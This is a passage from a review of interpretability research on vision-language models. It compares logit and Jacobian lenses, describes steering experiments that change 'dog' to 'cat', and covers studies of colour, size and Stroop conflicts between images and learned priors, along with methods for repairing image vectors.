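The Jacobian lens takes the later layers into account. It calculates how the word's final score would change if h_ℓ changed slightly, and averages this gradient over a set of images:

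v_w,ℓ = average of ∂(u_w · h_final) / ∂h_ℓ

Jacobian-lens score = v_w,ℓ · h_ℓ

Suppose vectors have just two numbers, the remaining layers only swap them, and the output vector for "dog" is (0, 1). An internal vector of (1, 0) then becomes (0, 1) and produces "dog". The logit lens gives it a score of 0 because it compares the vector with (0, 1) before the swap. The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to the internal vector is (1, 0), so the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 1.

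Lee and colleagues applied both lenses to GLM-5.2, whose language model was frozen throughout, to test whether the language model builds concepts such as "dog" from simpler visual features or receives them ready-made from the encoder and projector. On pictures of a dog on grass, the logit lens decoded the dog's patches as "grass" in the early layers and as "dog" only from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2025) found the same in LLaVA, whose language model is not frozen. These results suggest that the language model mostly builds the concepts itself, but the Jacobian lens decoded the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while still decoding most of the grass as "grass".

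Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe to separate object patches from background patches. On the projector's output it reached an AUC of 0.96, so it scores a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. The language model's 78 layers together raised the AUC by at most 0.03. They conclude that the concepts come from the projector and that the language model mainly translates them into its vocabulary.

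### What a dog on grass can't show

The main curves come from only two pictures, and the lenses chose between only two words. A lens that generally favoured "grass" would label the dog's patches "grass" whatever they contained. The researchers also identified the grass by its green colour, so a lens that only distinguished green from brown could have produced much the same maps.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with six pictures of dogs and six of cats, using outlines drawn by people. They measured how often "dog" beat "cat" on the dogs' patches, minus how often it did on the cats' patches. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it tended to favour "dog" even on the cats' patches. The control rules out the green grass as an explanation, but it covers only two familiar animals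 and doesn't show that colour, material or shape appears equally early.

The Jacobian lens also has a limitation, because its directions include, to a first approximation, the effects of the later layers. If those layers turn the texture of fur into the word "dog", the lens will score fur as "dog" before that happens. An early reading therefore shows that the vector contains something the model will convert into "dog", but the concept may not yet be complete. The probe doesn't have this problem, but it only separates an object from its background, which is easier than identifying the object.

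*LatentLens* also suggests that image vectors carry meaning from the start, including in systems with frozen language models. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three models that use CLIP, and similarly found that CLIP's features give the language model semantic information it can read directly. The language model can also make up for weaknesses in those features, so image vectors can arrive with meaning and still be processed further.

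The distance between image and text vectors fits this mixed account. In GLM-5.2, the average image vector and the average text vector are almost at right angles at the input (a cosine similarity of 0.02). The similarity rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. Even there, the two groups remain largely separable.

### Changing a dog into a cat

A vector can contain information that has no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Lee and colleagues took pictures of dogs and added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the image vectors at one layer of GLM-5.2. The added vector was 20% of the image vectors' average length. In at least 22 of 24 cases (12 pictures, two layers each), "cat" then scored higher than "dog", and the model's written answers changed to match.

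Random directions and two other control directions succeeded at most once in 24 cases. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question instead of the image never worked. The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. GLM-5.2 evidently uses this direction to identify the animal in the picture, and the animal's identity can change separately from its colour.

The same method failed on the three smaller Qwen3 systems tested, changing at most one answer in 12 at any strength. The Jacobian lens also worked poorly on these systems' image vectors. Yet the systems, whose language models were also frozen, named the animals correctly. So a correct answer does not require early, readable concepts, and Lee and colleagues' account of GLM-5.2 may not apply to frozen models in general.

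How early a concept becomes available could matter more for questions that also require a fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues observe in *Too Late to Recall* that many vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures than their original language models do from text. They describe recall from a picture as a two-step problem in which the model must first identify the pictured thing and then retrieve what it knows about it. If a model recognises an emperor penguin only in its later layers, the layers that would normally retrieve the colour of its belly may already have run. GLM-5.2's early "dog" readings suggest that it might avoid this delay, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it recalls facts from pictures.

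### When the picture contradicts what is usual

A language model can also answer wrongly when a picture contradicts what it learned from text. For example, it may favour "red" for a strawberry when the picture shows a blue one. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of such conflicts. They recoloured 575 pictured objects while keeping texture and shading, and made 877 pictures that reverse objects' relative sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry.

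Each picture came with two kinds of question. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is the colour in the picture, while the correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is the usual colour. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models with about 7 billion parameters each, none of which is a purely frozen design.

| Question and picture | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
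|---|---|---|---|
| "This", usual colour | 82.1 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| "This", changed colour | 81.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| "Most", usual colour | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| "Most", changed colour | 37.9 | 47.5 | 43.3 |

The models reported an unusual colour almost as accurately as a usual one. They erred mainly when asked what colour most strawberries are, because they answered from the picture instead of general knowledge. The effect was even stronger for size. When the pictures reversed the usual sizes, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the "most" questions fell from 96.6% to 23.2%.

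Golovanevsky and colleagues treat the "most" questions as a test of stored knowledge. But with a normal picture, the model can get the answer from the image, so the 84% figure does not measure stored knowledge. Asking the same questions without a picture would show how much stored knowledge a picture could overrule. The results still show that a picture can make a model worse at stating general visual facts.

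They also used the logit lens to track the answer across the layers. When LLaVA-NeXT received a "most" question with a changed picture, the probability of the usual answer rose in the middle and later layers, but the pictured answer often overtook it near the end. They interpreted this as competition between memory and image. The logit lens can be misleading at early layers, as the dog and cat pictures showed. It is probably more reliable here because they applied it at the last word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

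To control the outcome, they gave the model the same changed pictures with both kinds of question and averaged the difference between its internal vectors h:

S = (1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ with "this" − hᵢ with "most")

D is the number of examples. Adding S at the last position of the prompt, over several layers, pushes the model towards the answer shown in the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the usual answer. Adding S changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from usual to pictured, so both answers must have been available inside the model.

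*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on well-known visual illusions that have been altered so that the correct answer changes. A model that relied on the picture would change its answer too, but many models kept the original one. High accuracy on the unaltered illusions may therefore reflect memory of famous examples. The models tested are general vision-language models, so their language weights were probably changed in training rather than kept frozen.

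The results may differ because the visual evidence differs in strength. A blue strawberry is blue all over, whereas an illusion may depend on a small difference in length that the image vectors barely convey. When the evidence is weak, the model is more likely to give the usual answer. This is a guess, because the two studies use different models and questions. We also can't assume that either result holds for a frozen language model, which has had no training in when an image should override what it learned from text.

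### Colour errors and the encoder

When a model names the wrong colour in a natural photograph, it is hard to tell whether it misread the colour or relied on what the object usually looks like. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using plain shapes, which have no usual colour. They placed a square, circle, triangle or star in one of six colours at each of 81 positions and asked models to choose the colour from a list. They also tested CLIP alone by finding which colour word best matched the picture.

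The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for three of the colours. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo both build on CLIP's encoder.

| Model | Red | Blue | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 100 | 88 | 82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 83 | 56 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion | 88 | 74 | 2 |
| Molmo, 7 billion | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 100 | 99 | 100 |

CLIP and the LLaVA-NeXT models were all weakest on blue and cyan, so Rizzoli and colleagues attribute part of the errors to the encoder. But CLIP alone scored 82 on cyan, while the larger LLaVA-NeXT scored 2, so most of that loss must have arisen in the projector or the language model. The larger model may have called cyan "blue", which would be a naming problem.

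Molmo succeeds with the same encoder, but its training updated the whole system and may have improved the encoder's features, so its success doesn't establish that the colour was in CLIP's original features. Qwen2-VL's encoder and language model were also trained together. Rizzoli and colleagues describe LLaVA-NeXT as training only its projection layer, which would make it a frozen design. However, the usual LLaVA recipe also trains the language model, and Chandhok and colleagues describe such joint training. These scores are therefore not safe evidence about frozen models.

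CLIP identified 95% of the simple shapes, so encoders of this kind can recognize at least some outlines, despite the failure on ImageNetVC's shape questions. On sheen, which is closer to material, CLIP scored 49%, about the same as guessing (50%), and the best of the full models scored 64%. On object position, CLIP scored 14%, little better than guessing (11%), while LLaVA-NeXT scored 42% and 47%. As with the spatial probes, a poor score for the encoder alone didn't mean that its features lacked the information.

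### Colour words in the wrong colour

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used the Stroop task from psychology to study conflict between two features of the same picture. In this task, people see a colour word printed in another colour, such as "RED" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. The researchers printed each of ten colour words in each of ten colours, which gave 90 pictures where the word and the ink conflict.

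CLIP and a newer encoder, SigLIP-2, have no language model that could overrule what they encode. On pictures of color words written in a different color of ink, CLIP chose the right word 97.8% of the time from ten descriptions of the form "The text says red". It chose the right ink color only 20.0% of the time from descriptions such as "The text is written in red". SigLIP-2 scored 100% on the words and about 5% on the ink.

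The encoders still retained the ink colour, though. When the researchers replaced the colour words with meaningless letter strings, CLIP chose the right ink about 78% of the time. The low score probably reflects how the test reads the encoder. A picture of the word "RED" resembles any sentence containing "red", including one about red ink. A trained probe would better measure how much colour information remains when the word conflicts with the ink.

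CLIP's features nonetheless represent the word more strongly than the ink colour. Teker and colleagues estimated a direction for each word and each ink colour. The word directions were about twice as long as the ink directions (6.36 against 2.99), and the ink directions pointed nearly the same way (average cosine similarity 0.79). Swapping one word direction for another always moved CLIP's preference to the new word, but swapping ink directions moved it to the new colour in only 37% of cases.

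They then asked six full models, "What color is the word in this image?" Two of them, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, have frozen language models. InstructBLIP named only the ink in 28.9% of the conflicting pictures. BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink in 31.1%, but also leaned towards the word. LLaVA, whose language model is not frozen, named the ink in 54.4%, and Kosmos-2 never did. Because the models also differ in size, encoder and training data, these scores don't show whether freezing matters. The question is also ambiguous, since "red" could be a reasonable answer for the word "RED".

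The accuracy of Qwen2-VL, which is not frozen either, depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was right 60.0% of the time when asked directly for the ink colour in one word, but only 31.1% of the time with a longer prompt that told it to ignore the written word. Across nine other prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. With the best prompt, information about the colour got from the picture to the answer almost every time, so most of the failures with other prompts happened even though the model had that information.

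### Repairing the image vectors

If the language model receives usable information and neglects it, a small change to the image vectors might be enough. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, tried this for objects that are rare in training data, such as bollards. They first learned one vector for each kind of object, using cropped pictures and written descriptions. A new cross-attention layer then lets the image vectors V collect information from these object vectors W:

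V′ = V + CrossAttention(V, W)

Training changed this layer while the vision-language model stayed frozen, and a penalty kept V′ close to V. The system also adds the names of the three most likely objects to the prompt. On CODA-LM, a set of questions about driving scenes, the two changes together raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 46.5 to 72.8 out of 100. The changed image vectors alone gave 70.2, and the added names alone gave 55.8. The full method also raised Qwen2.5-VL from 67.9 to 75.4.

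With the image vectors alone, all information about the particular picture comes from V. V must therefore have held enough to select a suitable object vector, even though LLaVA-1.5 often failed to name the object. But part of the gain may have come from the new layer learning what kind of answer earns a high score, since it was trained on 10,727 questions and answers from the same dataset. Training a layer in the same way but without the object vectors would help to separate the two effects.

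Cui and colleagues found that encoders emphasise coarse and fine detail in nearly the same proportions whatever the image, even after fine-tuning. To fix this, they break the image into coarse, medium and fine patterns and add these at three depths of the encoder, guided by the question. The table shows their LLaVA-1.5 test of the claim that a fully frozen language model may miss the new detail. TextVQA tests reading text in photographs, ChartQA tests reading charts, and POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there.

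| Version | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ChartQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 18.1 | 86.6 |
| New detail, language model not adapted | 76.3 | 58.9 | 17.2 | 85.9 |
| New detail, first four layers adapted | 82.8 | 68.5 | 24.6 | 89.0 |
| New detail, whole language model unfrozen | 82.2 | 67.0 | 24.5 | 88.2 |

Without adaptation, the new detail did not improve the average score. Cui and colleagues report a drop of 7.8 points from the full system, though the listed scores give about 6.7. Either figure supports their claim about this system. But the projector was also frozen, so nothing between the encoder and the language model could adjust to the changed features. Training the projector might have made the detail usable without changing the language model, as it did for visual correspondence in GLM-5.2.

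The method of Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since their new layer sits after the projector and its output worked well with a frozen language model. However, LLaVA-1.5's language model had already been trained on images before either repair. Of these repairs, only the retraining of GLM-5.2's projector tests a language model with no visual training.

Other remedies add no new weights. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the parts of the picture that matter for the question, then mask the picture so that those parts stand out. The method requires no training, and it improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. It can help when a model attends to the right place and still answers wrongly, but it can't restore a detail that the encoder never recorded. To address conflicts between the picture and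 the model's memory, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* proposes training models on pairs of pictures in which a small change reverses the answer, so that a model that repeats the usual answer gets one picture in each pair wrong.
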